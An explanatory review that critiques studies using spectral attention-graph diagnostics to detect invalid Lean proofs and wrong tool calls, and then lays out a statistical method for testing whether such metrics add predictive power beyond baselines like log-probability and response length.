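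| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 | 84.8 | 75.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 | 83.9 | 73.6 |

Each held-out set contains only about 91 proofs, so an accuracy of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 8 points. The nested figures are more precise. Each outer round used about 363 labelled proofs from the same benchmark, although Noël calls the nested figures a worst case without access to the target distribution.

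The method is "training-free" in the sense that its diagnostics have no learned weights, but it still needs some labels. A threshold tuned on Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of about 50% on three other models, and Noël recommends recalibrating it with about 50 labelled examples.

The best diagnostic also differs between models. Noël suggests that smoothness works best on Mistral-7B because the model limits each token's attention to the latest 4,096 tokens. However, Noël reports that proofs are typically under 1,000 tokens long, too short for the limit to have any effect. Smoothness also gave the largest effect on Phi-3.5-mini, which has no such limit, and nested cross-validation most often chose HFER rather than smoothness for Mistral.

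### Labels that depend on the score

The spectral score often classified a proof as valid when Lean had rejected it. Noël inspected these cases, concluded that many of the proofs were mathematically sound, and relabeled those as valid. Noël says the score detects "Platonic validity", meaning logical coherence whether or not the proof compiles.

A correct proof can fail to compile. Lean rejected one proof in the paper, which shows that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, because the check ran out of time. But the relabelling started with proofs on which the score and Lean disagreed, so it could turn the score's apparent errors into successes. Noël does not describe a similar search for proofs that both Lean and the score had wrongly rejected.

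The number of relabelled proofs also varies by model, from 33 for Qwen2.5-7B to 51 for Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. All seven models processed the same 454 proofs, so some proofs must count as valid for one model and invalid for another, even though a proof's logical soundness can't depend on which model processes it.

Two raters audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and agreed well (Cohen's κ of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

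| Reason Lean rejected the proof | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Minor structural problems in a sound proof | 37.3 |
| Environment or missing imports | 27.5 |
| Time or computation limit | 13.7 |
| Incomplete, with the model admitting failure | 13.7 |
| Syntax or version problems | 7.8 |

Noël adds the first two rows and concludes that 64.8% were logically structured but failed for technical reasons. Timeouts and version problems could reasonably belong in this group too. The incomplete proofs appear to have been relabelled as valid, even though they do not reasonably fit there.

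The relabelling could greatly affect accuracy. With the new labels, Llama-3.1-8B's tuned accuracy is 94.1%, or about 427 correct classifications. If the threshold classified all 39 relabelled proofs as valid, its accuracy against Lean's original verdicts would be about 85.5%. The nested accuracy is almost the same, at 85.9%, but Noël doesn't specify which labels the nested test used. If it used Lean's verdicts, the relabelling could explain nearly all of the gap between the tuned and nested accuracies. Always guessing "invalid" would be right 66% of the time on the original labels and 57% on the new ones.

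### Human and machine authorship

Before relabelling, every valid proof had a human author and every invalid one came from a model. A metric that measured only whether a proof was written in a human style would therefore separate the two groups perfectly without detecting any errors.

Results from the first layer suggest that surface features play a large part in separating valid from invalid proofs. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Fiedler value there averaged 0.536 for valid proofs and 0.412 for invalid ones (*d* = 3.02). The first layer's attention depends only on token embeddings and positions, so it could reflect vocabulary, layout or length, but it's hard to see how it could reflect whether a step follows from earlier ones.

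Noël ran two controls for authorship. The first compared 16 relabelled proofs with 16 invalid ones. Models generated all 32, and Lean rejected them all. The Fiedler value at the last layer separated the groups (*d* = 1.30, p = 0.002), but no other diagnostic separated them significantly. Noël calls the result suggestive, but it is weaker than that because the spectral score had already classified the relabelled proofs as valid. A difference in a spectral diagnostic is therefore partly a result of how Noël chose the proofs.

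The second control is better. Noël made 40 damaged versions of human-written proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas. At the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the damage raised HFER from 0.331 to 0.378 (*d* = 1.10). In the main comparison, HFER at that layer was 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid ones, so the increase from damage was about 40% as large as the difference between valid and invalid proofs.

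But damaging a proof also changes its text. Deleting a step makes the proof shorter, and a substituted lemma may be unlikely in its context. Noël did not compare these edits with ones that keep the proof valid, such as renaming a variable or replacing a step with an equivalent one, so the control shows that HFER changes when an edit breaks a proof, but not that the loss of validity causes the change.

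Wording alone can have a large effect on these diagnostics. In *Spectral Archaeology* (2026), Noël rewrote active sentences in the passive voice, which preserves their basic meaning. For English sentences in Phi-3-mini, this reduced the Fiedler value at layer 2 from about 0.90 to 0.14. The value fell similarly in Phi-3.5-mini but barely changed in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. A comparison of human and machine proofs therefore needs a control for style, although this result concerns a different diagnostic and layer from the *d* of 3.30 in Phi-3.5-mini.

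### Length and difficulty

Noël divided the proofs into five groups by length and found accuracies between 91.1% and 97.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't rule out length as an explanation. If most short proofs were valid and most long ones invalid, a rule based only on length could be accurate in every group. The share of valid proofs in each group would show how accurate such a rule could be, but Noël doesn't report it.

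The effect shrinks sharply as proofs become more complex. The table groups proofs by their number of tactics, the commands that tell Lean how to carry out each step.

| Tactics in the proof | Number of proofs | Cohen's *d*, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 6.69 |
| 2–3 | 69 | 3.29 |
| 4–6 | 72 | 2.09 |
| 7 or more | 206 | 1.31 |

For normally distributed scores, a *d* of 1.31 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the overall *d* of 3.00. Nearly half the proofs are in the last row, and an automatic check would be most useful for longer proofs. Noël suggests elsewhere that the signal is stronger for complex reasoning, because the method classified all 12 olympiad problems correctly. With so few problems, the 95% interval for that accuracy runs from 73.5% to 100%.

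### Redundant diagnostics and impossible values

The four diagnostics are not independent. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, HFER and spectral entropy have a correlation of −0.975, so either one nearly determines the other. The Fiedler value is less correlated with HFER (−0.288). But the redundancy depends on the layer. At layer 8, HFER separated the proofs with a *d* of 2.39 (95% interval 1.99 to 2.83), while spectral entropy had a *d* of only 0.08.

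Noël describes valid proofs as having higher smoothness and spectral entropy in every architecture, but in the detailed results the direction of the difference changes between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, spectral entropy was lower for valid proofs at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) and higher at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). In the middle layers of the Llama models, invalid proofs were smoother. A user therefore needs labelled examples to choose both the direction and the threshold.

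Some reported values are impossible under the definitions. Smoothness is 1 minus a weighted average of ratios between 0 and 1, so it must also lie between 0 and 1. But Noël reports an average of 1.005 for invalid proofs at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and −0.144 at layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini. The code must have computed something other than the published formula. This affects the headline result because the *d* of 3.30 is for smoothness.

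The averaging over heads has a similar problem. Noël weights each head by its total attention, but acknowledges that this total is the same for every head in a standard transformer. Weighted and plain averages should therefore agree exactly, yet a robustness check gives a *d* of 3.00 for one and 2.91 for the other.

The abstract also mentions a causal ablation that traces the signal to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. The rest of the paper doesn't describe this experiment, and its limitations section calls the method a correlation-based diagnostic.

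### Informal reasoning

In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect size fell from a *d* of 3.02 on Lean proofs to 0.78 on 227 step-by-step solutions to ordinary mathematics problems. The best diagnostic was now the Fiedler value at layer 14. Its accuracy was 77.1%, one solution better than the 76.6% from always choosing the more common label. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, accuracy was 68.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

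Noël argues that errors in formal proofs cause local disruptions, which HFER detects, while informal errors break the connections between parts of an argument. Authorship could be a simpler explanation. If models wrote both the correct and incorrect solutions, as is usual for samples of this kind, a difference between human and machine writing couldn't contribute to the score. Noël limits the paper's claims to Lean proofs.

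### Comparison with the model's own probabilities

The most relevant check of whether the spectral test adds value compares it with two simple baselines from the model's output, the log-probability of a proof's text and the entropy of the next-token probabilities (token entropy).

Noël compared how well they choose among Llama-3.1-8B's 16 attempts at each theorem. First-choice success is how often the chosen attempt was correct.

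| Score | First-choice success (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4 | – |
| Token entropy | 30.4 | 0.971 |
| Log-probability | 29.8 | 0.979 |
| HFER | 34.2 | 0.962 |
| Log-probability and HFER combined | 37.1 | 0.988 |

HFER has the lowest AUROC of the three individual scores but the best first-choice success. Noël attributes this to log-probability favouring fluent but incoherent proofs, which HFER penalises. The two metrics also measure different abilities, since separating easy theorems from hard ones can raise a score's AUROC, but first-choice success depends on ranking several proofs of the same theorem.

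The combined score is the best evidence in the paper that HFER adds predictive power. It beat log-probability alone by 7.3 points in first-choice success and 0.009 in AUROC. Noël subtracted the standardised HFER from the standardised log-probability, so there were no weights to overfit. On Phi-3.5-mini, HFER alone also beat log-probability, 37.8% to 31.2%.

But Noël gives no confidence intervals for these results. Even if the test used all 488 MiniF2F problems, each success rate would have a margin of error of about 4 points. A paired comparison on the same theorems would show more clearly whether the gains are real. Another useful test would be whether combining log-probability with token entropy or proof length works equally well.

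HFER compares less favourably with supervised probes than the abstract suggests. A published hallucination probe trained on millions of labels had an AUROC of 0.981, and a linear probe trained on 363 labelled proofs had 0.949. HFER reached 0.962 with 50 labelled examples and 0.923 with none. According to the abstract, HFER achieves 98% of the supervised AUROC "with zero labels", but that percentage matches the result with 50 labels. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so those labels must have helped to choose something else, perhaps the layer.

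Noël doesn't compare the diagnostics with attention entropy, attention rollout, the logit lens or gradient saliency, so the results can't show whether a Laplacian captures more about a proof than the average entropy of the same attention matrices.

### Errors in tool calls

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) tested whether the four diagnostics could detect tool calls with invented function names or wrong parameters. Tool calls are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Each of three models made 1,000 calls, of which 20% to 22% were wrong.

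In the most prominent result, smoothness at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B flagged 213 of 217 errors, or 98.2%. But only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were wrong, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging the same number at random would catch about 196 errors. The AUROC was 0.541, close to chance.

Other layers and combinations did much better. The table compares them with perplexity.

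| AUROC for wrong calls | Perplexity | Smoothness, best layer | Best five diagnostics combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.761 | 0.845 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.804 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.28 | 0.812 | 0.875 |

Perplexity on Qwen is informative when its direction is reversed, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. The combined scores look clearly better than perplexity, and Mistral's has a 95% interval of 0.874 to 0.925, but that interval doesn't account for the search over diagnostics and layers. Four diagnostics at 32 layers give 128 candidates and more than 264 million possible sets of five. Noël set thresholds on held-out examples but reports no nested cross-validation for the choice of diagnostics.

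The direction of the effect also changed. Correct tool calls had lower spectral entropy than wrong ones, whereas in the proof study Noël associates higher spectral entropy with valid proofs. Noël interprets both patterns as signs of sound reasoning, so we can't use that interpretation to predict the direction on a new task.

### Other uses and replication

The earlier paper *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (Noël, 2025) linked the Fiedler value to model performance. Across 20 languages, the change in Phi-3-mini's Fiedler value between active and passive sentences had a correlation of −0.976 with the change in how well the model predicted the text. The value changed by −0.446 in English, by −0.134 in French, and by close to zero in the other languages. A single outlier like English can produce a correlation that strong. In Llama-3.2-1B, which had no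 such outlier, the correlation was −0.143.

The first use of the diagnostics by another group was to study number sequences rather than validity. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B constant, periodic or chaotic sequences. Simpler sequences produced better-connected attention graphs and lower HFER, and the differences grew with sequence length. The broad pattern also appeared in other models, including Phi-4 and SmolLM3.

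These results are evidence that the diagnostics measure something systematic about how models process text. They also suggest another explanation for the proof results. Noël treats low HFER and high connectivity as signs of valid reasoning, but both also occur when the input is simple and regular. Bao and colleagues normalised the Fiedler value to make texts of different lengths easier to compare, whereas Noël's main analysis used the unnormalised value.

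No independent group appears to have repeated the proof experiment, although the benchmark and Noël's code are public and the full set of experiments takes less than three hours on one A100 GPU.

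## How to test whether a new spectral metric adds predictive power

Noël improved the choice among proofs by adding HFER to log-probability, but log-probability was the only baseline included. A stronger test compares a predictor that uses everything already available with one that also uses the spectral metric, evaluating both on the same unseen answers.

### Fixing the target first

The researcher should choose which behaviour to predict, such as whether an answer to a trivia question is wrong, and label every answer before computing the metric. Otherwise the labels can depend on the score, as they did in Noël's relabelled proofs. The model under test should also write both the right and the wrong answers, so that the metric can't separate them by differences in authorship.

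The labelling method can change which metric ranks first. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) labelled the same answers with ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the meaning was correct. For Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini labels. This is a drop of 31%; the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower number. eRank, a spectral metric computed from hidden states, ranked first with ROUGE labels (0.925) and second with GPT-4o-mini labels (0.678). Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are, ranked first with GPT-4o-mini labels (0.729).

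Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is *a* = K + (1 − K)*c*. A perfect measure of the model's knowledge would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it couldn't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Its AUROC would be

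$$\frac{K + \tfrac12(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) applies this to Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of four-option science questions correctly. This gives a K of 18.1% and a ceiling of 0.735, so the observed AUROC of 0.605 is less poor than it looks. The ceiling assumes that the model guesses evenly among all the options, so the AUROC could exceed it if the model can rule some out.

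### Turning the baselines into features

The metrics produce outputs of very different shapes, so the researcher needs a written rule for reducing each one to a few numbers per answer. One reasonable set of rules is:

| Baseline | Features for each answer |
|---|---|
| Output length | Number of tokens, entered as a flexible curve |
| Log-probability | Average and lowest value over the answer's tokens |
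| Token entropy | Average and highest value over the answer's tokens |
| Attention entropy | Sink weight and content entropy for each head, averaged over the answer |
| Attention rollout | Share of the score on the question, and the entropy of the scores, after removing the first token |
| Logit lens | Entropy at each layer, and the log-probability of the token the model actually produced |
| Probing classifier | Estimated log-odds of an error at each layer |
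| Gradient saliency | Share of the total gradient norm on the question, and the entropy of the shares |

These rules give anywhere from one number to thousands. To keep the tuning equal, the researcher can compress every large set to the same number of components and try the same number of settings for each metric. If the researcher searches over 1,024 heads for the spectral metric but uses a single average for attention entropy, any difference in their results partly reflects the extra search.

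The probe needs extra care because it is trained on labelled answers. Its scores are far better on those answers than on new ones, so a second classifier trained on those scores would give the probe too much weight. The researcher should train the probe on some of the questions and use only its scores for the others.

### Comparing the two predictors

The baseline predictor can be a regularised logistic regression on the features in the table, and the second predictor can be the same regression with the spectral features added. Each gives a probability *p* that an answer is wrong. The researcher then compares their AUROC and their log-loss on unseen answers. With *y* equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, log-loss over *n* answers is

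$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i\ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

AUROC depends only on the ranking, while log-loss also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. For the best possible predictors, the reduction in log-loss equals the conditional mutual information in Zhong and colleagues' bound. In the example where a probability of 0.9 moves to 0.8 or 1.0, expected log-loss falls from 0.325 to 0.250 nats, but accuracy doesn't change.

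AUROC and calibration error can lead to different conclusions. Althoubi fitted a combination of six confidence signals on one family of models and applied it to another. In five of the six pairings, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, close to the 0.819 to 0.870 of combinations fitted on the same family. But a combination fitted on Gemma-3 and applied to Olmo-3 had an average calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3 itself. This difference matters for an alarm set at a fixed probability.

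The researcher uses nested cross-validation to choose the layers, heads, number of eigenvalues and strength of regularisation separately for each predictor, and to decide whether high or low values of the metric indicate a hallucination. Dahlem and colleagues use the test labels to make this last decision, because they report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. With 618 answers divided evenly between the two classes, pure noise scored this way would average about 0.52.

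**Paired intervals** make small gains easier to detect. The researcher resamples the questions with replacement a few thousand times, recalculates the AUROC with and without the new metric each time, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Questions that are hard for one predictor tend to be hard for the other, so much of the random variation cancels. When Dahlem and colleagues added their asymmetry coefficient to a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, the separate 95% intervals overlapped considerably, at 0.696–0.747 without it and 0.721–0.770 with it, but the interval for the paired difference was 0.014–0.034, entirely above zero. The baseline used only other spectral metrics, so the gain doesn't show that the coefficient adds anything to log-probability or attention entropy.

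Testing many combinations also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of voting method, dataset and model to see whether weighting a model's sampled answers by confidence beats a simple majority vote. Five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance, and none remained significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/280, the next below 0.05/279, and so on. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so even a signal with a good AUROC rarely changed the decision. A study of an error detector should therefore also report how many wrong answers each predictor catches for a fixed amount of human review, such as 10% of all answers.

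### When a second score helps

Whether a new metric helps depends on its own accuracy and its overlap with the baseline. The effect is easy to calculate when both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and among wrong ones. Let d₁ be the difference between the baseline's averages for wrong and right answers, d₂ the same difference for the new metric, and *r* the correlation between the two scores within each class.

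Subtracting *r* times the baseline from the new metric removes the part that the baseline predicts. The class averages of the remainder differ by d₂ − r d₁, and its standard deviation is √(1 − r²), so its Cohen's *d* is

$$d_{\text{new}} = \frac{d_2 - r d_1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The remainder is uncorrelated with the baseline within each class. If two uncorrelated scores with standard deviation 1 have separations *a* and *b*, weights *w* and *v* give their sum a separation of (wa + vb)/√(w² + v²). This is largest when the weights are proportional to *a* and *b*, and the maximum is √(a² + b²). The best combination of the baseline and the new metric therefore has a separation D, where

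$$D^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2-r d_1)^2}{1-r^2}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between the scores of two random answers, which are independent and each have variance 1.

Suppose the baseline has a *d* of 1.0 and an AUROC of 0.760, and the new metric has a *d* of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.714.

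| Correlation within each class | Separation of the best combination | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 0.817 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.796 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.773 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.760 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.766 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the new metric adds nothing, because 0.8 − 0.8 × 1.0 is 0. The same is true whenever *r* equals d₂/d₁. At 0.9 the metric helps slightly again, now mainly by measuring the baseline's noise, which the combination subtracts. Even a metric that is useless by itself can help a great deal in this way. With a d₂ of 0 and a correlation of 0.8, the best combination reaches an AUROC of 0.881. A metric's own AUROC therefore can't show whether it adds predictive power.

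The correlation between the two scores has to be measured separately within each class, right answers and wrong answers. Both scores tend to be higher on wrong answers, so they are correlated across the whole dataset even if they are unrelated within each class. In this example, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a within-class correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.33 overall.

The example also indicates how much data a study needs. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers, the baseline's AUROC has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, slightly more than the gain from 0.760 to 0.796. The paired difference has a margin of roughly 0.025, enough to detect that gain but not one of 0.01. Fitting the weights on limited data would add error.

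### Length as a rival explanation

Studies of spectral metrics omit response length more often than any other baseline. Janiak and colleagues compared response length with established hallucination detectors on three question-answering datasets, using labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
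| Average length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the sampled lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

EigenScore is a spectral metric that uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix to measure how much a model's internal representations of its sampled answers differ. The average length of the answers beat EigenScore on Mistral, and the spread of their lengths slightly beat it on Llama. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may measure little besides length. Semantic entropy beat every length score on both models, so length doesn't make all detectors redundant.

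Spectral metrics can depend on text length even when the attention pattern stays the same. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, token *i* has a weight of 1/*i* on itself. AttentionScore, the average logarithm of these weights, is −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.64 for one of 100. Dahlem and colleagues found that controlling for length lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. On HaluEval with Pythia-160M, the AUROC fell by about 0.13 for conductance and about 0.09 for metrics based on hidden states, but barely changed for the entropy of the output probabilities.

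The same problem affects scores that appear to measure something other than length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict. Long solutions contain more words of every kind and are more often wrong.

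### Comparing answers of similar length

**Residualisation** removes the part of a score that length predicts. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the score from length, then keeps the difference between each actual score and the line. If the score counts hedging words and every solution contains exactly one per 100 tokens, every difference is zero, leaving no signal. A straight line can't fully remove the effect of length if the relationship is curved.

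Dahlem and colleagues therefore combine residualisation with grouping. They divide the answers into bins of similar length, residualise the scores within each bin, and calculate an AUROC there. The length-controlled AUROC is the weighted average

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{LC}} = \sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{AUROC}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{n_{+,b}\,n_{-,b}}{\sum_{b'} n_{+,b'}\,n_{-,b'}}$$

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of hallucinated and factual answers in a bin. The weight is the bin's share of all the pairs that the method compares.

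If length nearly determines the label, a small part of the data determines most of the length-controlled result. Suppose the short, medium and long bins each contain 100 answers, of which 2, 50 and 98 are hallucinated. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each non-hallucinated answer in the same bin gives 196, 2,500 and 196 pairs, so the medium bin determines 86% of the result. In HaluEval, the share of hallucinated answers similarly ranges from a few percent in the shortest quarter to about 99% in the longest, and Dahlem and colleagues warn that its length-controlled results are the least secure of their three benchmarks.

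Controlling for answer length can remove real signal, because harder problems often need longer answers and a metric that detects difficulty will then correlate with length. In Althoubi's experiments, length alone predicted which solutions to open-ended mathematics problems were correct, with AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 on one benchmark. Althoubi graded the answers by exact match, so grading bias against long answers can't explain this result. ROUGE labels can introduce such a bias. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were accurate.

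Controlling for length can be misleading, as the Gaussian example shows. Suppose the new metric now has a *d* of 1.0, length has a *d* of 0.8, and their correlation within each class is 0.8. Length then adds no predictive power beyond the metric's. But comparing only answers of equal length lowers the metric's AUROC from 0.760 to 0.664, because it removes the information the metric shares with length.

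Including length in both predictors avoids choosing between these interpretations. If the second predictor does better, the metric adds predictive power beyond length, and neither predictor discards a useful signal. The baseline should allow a curved relationship with length, for example by including its logarithm. Unnormalised attention entropy grows with the logarithm of length when attention is uniform, so it could appear to add information to a linear baseline. The length-controlled AUROC is still worth reporting as a separate check.

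### Matrices with the same received attention

A spectral metric can also improve on all these baselines without using the structure of the attention graph. LapEigvals, for example, depends only on how much attention each token receives and how much it gives itself. A degree-preserving null matrix tests for this by keeping how much attention each token receives but randomising which tokens give it.

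One way to build such a matrix is to choose two rows, *i* and *k*, and two columns, *j* and *l*, that the causal mask allows for both rows. The researcher then moves a small weight ε around the four entries:

$$a_{ij}-\varepsilon,\quad a_{il}+\varepsilon,\quad a_{kj}+\varepsilon,\quad a_{kl}-\varepsilon$$

Each row and column has one addition and one subtraction, so its total stays the same. Repeating this many times, without letting any entry become negative, scrambles the connections. If the researcher also leaves the diagonal unchanged, LapEigvals gives the same eigenvalues for the original matrix and every null matrix.

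For other metrics, the researcher computes the value *m* on the original and on perhaps 50 null matrices, then uses the standardised difference as the score:

$$z = \frac{m-\text{average over nulls}}{\text{standard deviation over nulls}}$$

In Dahlem and colleagues' experiments, this adjustment removed most of the signal from conductance but not from the second singular value. Their theorem that many spectral metrics can't detect the direction of attention doesn't predict this difference, since it applies equally to both metrics.

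Standardising doesn't remove the effect of length. A quantity computed over more tokens usually varies less between random matrices, so the same deviation gives a larger *z* in a longer text. Dahlem and colleagues also used null matrices that preserve attention entropy, and these raised the AUROC of conductance on HaluEval from 0.69 to 0.77 for BERT. These AUROCs appear not to control for length, which alone scored 0.96 on that dataset, although Dahlem and colleagues argue that the increase rules out an artefact of short texts.

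The most direct check is to add received attention and self-attention to the baseline predictor, compressed in the same way as the spectral features. If the spectral metric still improved prediction over that baseline, that would be good evidence that the connections themselves matter. Computing the metric on a copy of the model with random weights can also help show how much of the gain comes from surface features of the text.

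### New datasets and reversed directions

A metric that improves prediction on one dataset may worsen it on another. Conductance is the clearest example. Dahlem and colleagues found that its effect reversed between datasets, with a *d* of −2.6 on HaluEval and +0.3 on MedHallu. When they divided each dataset into thirds by conductance, 47.5% of HaluEval's hallucinations were in the lowest third and 45.1% of MedHallu's were in the highest.

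They attribute the reversal to two kinds of failure, with attention too concentrated when a model hallucinates on HaluEval and too diffuse when it hallucinates on MedHallu. Answer length is a simpler possible explanation. Hallucinated answers are longer on HaluEval, where the correlation between length and hallucination is +0.70, and shorter on MedHallu, where it is −0.21. A metric that fell as answers got longer would reverse in the same way. The direction also stayed the same across length bins in only 7 of 12 model-dataset combinations.

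Cross-validation on a single dataset can't reveal this problem. The researcher should use all the datasets except one to fit both predictors and choose the direction, layers and heads, then test the predictors on the dataset left out. If the metric needs 50 to 100 labelled answers from the new dataset to set its direction, as Dahlem and colleagues suggest for theirs, the researcher should give the baseline predictor the same labelled answers.

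Small gains can disappear on datasets that weren't used for fitting. Althoubi's combination of six signals beat simple agreement between sampled answers by an average of 0.0118 in AUROC over five datasets, including the one used to fit it. On the other four, the average difference was −0.0003. Length also lost between 0.079 and 0.220 in AUROC outside the original dataset.

Althoubi also reports that a signal can reverse direction within one model. In the combination for Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the final answer had a weight of +0.129 with the model's reasoning mode off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi concludes that, with reasoning on, greater confidence in the answer predicts an error. The weights alone don't establish this, because the other five signals share information with log-probability. In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.9, the new metric gets a negative weight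 even though higher values go with wrong answers. The AUROC of log-probability alone in each mode would show whether its direction reverses.

### Errors that follow familiar associations

Some errors are hard to detect with any measure of uncertainty because the model makes them confidently. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such errors deliberately in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They wrote profiles of 20,000 fictional people in which the surname determined attributes such as birth city with probability ρ; otherwise, the attribute was random. A model trained on these profiles can learn to guess an unfamiliar person's attributes from the surname alone.

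Wang and colleagues tested perplexity, two entropy scores, an attention score and a linear probe. Some of these detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but most performed poorly when it was 0.9. The same happened when they further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the profiles.

They then looked for the effect in ordinary factual questions. For each question, they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. With GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the detectors did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because a wrong answer closely related to the question may be hard to detect for other reasons.

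A researcher could repeat the surname experiment with the two predictors and measure the gain at each value of ρ. If the spectral metric helps only when ρ is low, it probably detects the same uncertainty as token entropy. A gain at ρ = 0.9 would be more valuable, since the existing detectors fail there.

### Intervening on the selected heads

A metric can predict errors without identifying their cause. A researcher who also claims that certain heads produce the behaviour should remove those heads and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Xu (2026) used this design in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* to test a spectral score that measures how many directions a head's outputs cover across different inputs.

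In a small model trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text, the score identified four heads in the first layer. In a 124-million-parameter model, Xu removed the six highest-scoring heads and tested whether the model could continue a repeated pair of tokens.

| Heads removed | Code-word accuracy, 51M model | Repetition accuracy, 124M model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 16.1% |
| Selected by the spectral score | 15.1% | 0.85% |
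| Random, same layers | 84.7% | 10.6% |
| All heads in those layers | 12.9% | 0% |

The first result is clear, but in the larger model the random-head control also reduced accuracy, by 5.5 points. Xu describes the selected heads' effect as about four times as large, but their 15.3-point drop is about 2.8 times as large. Repeating the control with many random selections of heads would show how much its effect varies.

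Three of the six selected heads changed accuracy by no more than one point when removed individually, and Xu calls them false positives. But removing heads one at a time can miss heads that compensate for one another. In the smaller model, one of the four selected heads reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points when removed alone, but removing all four reduced it by 69 points.

To apply this to hallucinations, the researcher would remove the heads that contribute most to the spectral predictor and measure the change in the error rate. Repeating the test with heads chosen by a simple measure, such as sink weight, would show whether the spectral calculation helped to find heads that affect the error rate.

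### Computing cost

Log-probability and token entropy take almost no extra compute, since the model computes the output probabilities anyway. Attention-based metrics require the attention matrices, which fast implementations of attention usually don't store. With 1,024 heads and two bytes per weight, the matrices take about 2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and about 200 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens. Processing one layer at a time reduces the memory needed.

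Computing column averages takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, while computing all the singular values takes time proportional to its cube. The eigenvalues of a causal matrix don't require such a calculation. Dahlem and colleagues ran all their experiments, with models of up to eight billion parameters, on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. These metrics can't be computed for models available only through an online service that doesn't provide attention weights.

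The fairest comparison gives each predictor the same amount of compute. An obvious alternative to computing a spectral metric is sampling more answers, and agreement between eight answers was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's study. A spectral metric that needs only one answer could be worthwhile even if it predicts slightly less well than agreement.

### Results for and against a new metric

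The researcher should decide in advance how large a gain would be useful. If the smallest useful gain is 0.01 in AUROC, an interval for the gain from −0.004 to 0.006 is evidence against the metric. An interval from −0.010 to 0.040 is inconclusive, and more data is needed.

| Test | Evidence for the metric | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers, with all baselines | The paired interval for the AUROC gain lies above the chosen minimum, and log-loss falls | The whole interval lies below the minimum |
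| Length | The gain remains when both predictors include a flexible length curve | The gain disappears |
| Graph structure | The gain remains when the baseline includes received attention and self-attention | These simpler quantities predict errors equally well |
| New datasets | The gain remains with the same direction, layers and heads | The direction has to change for each dataset |
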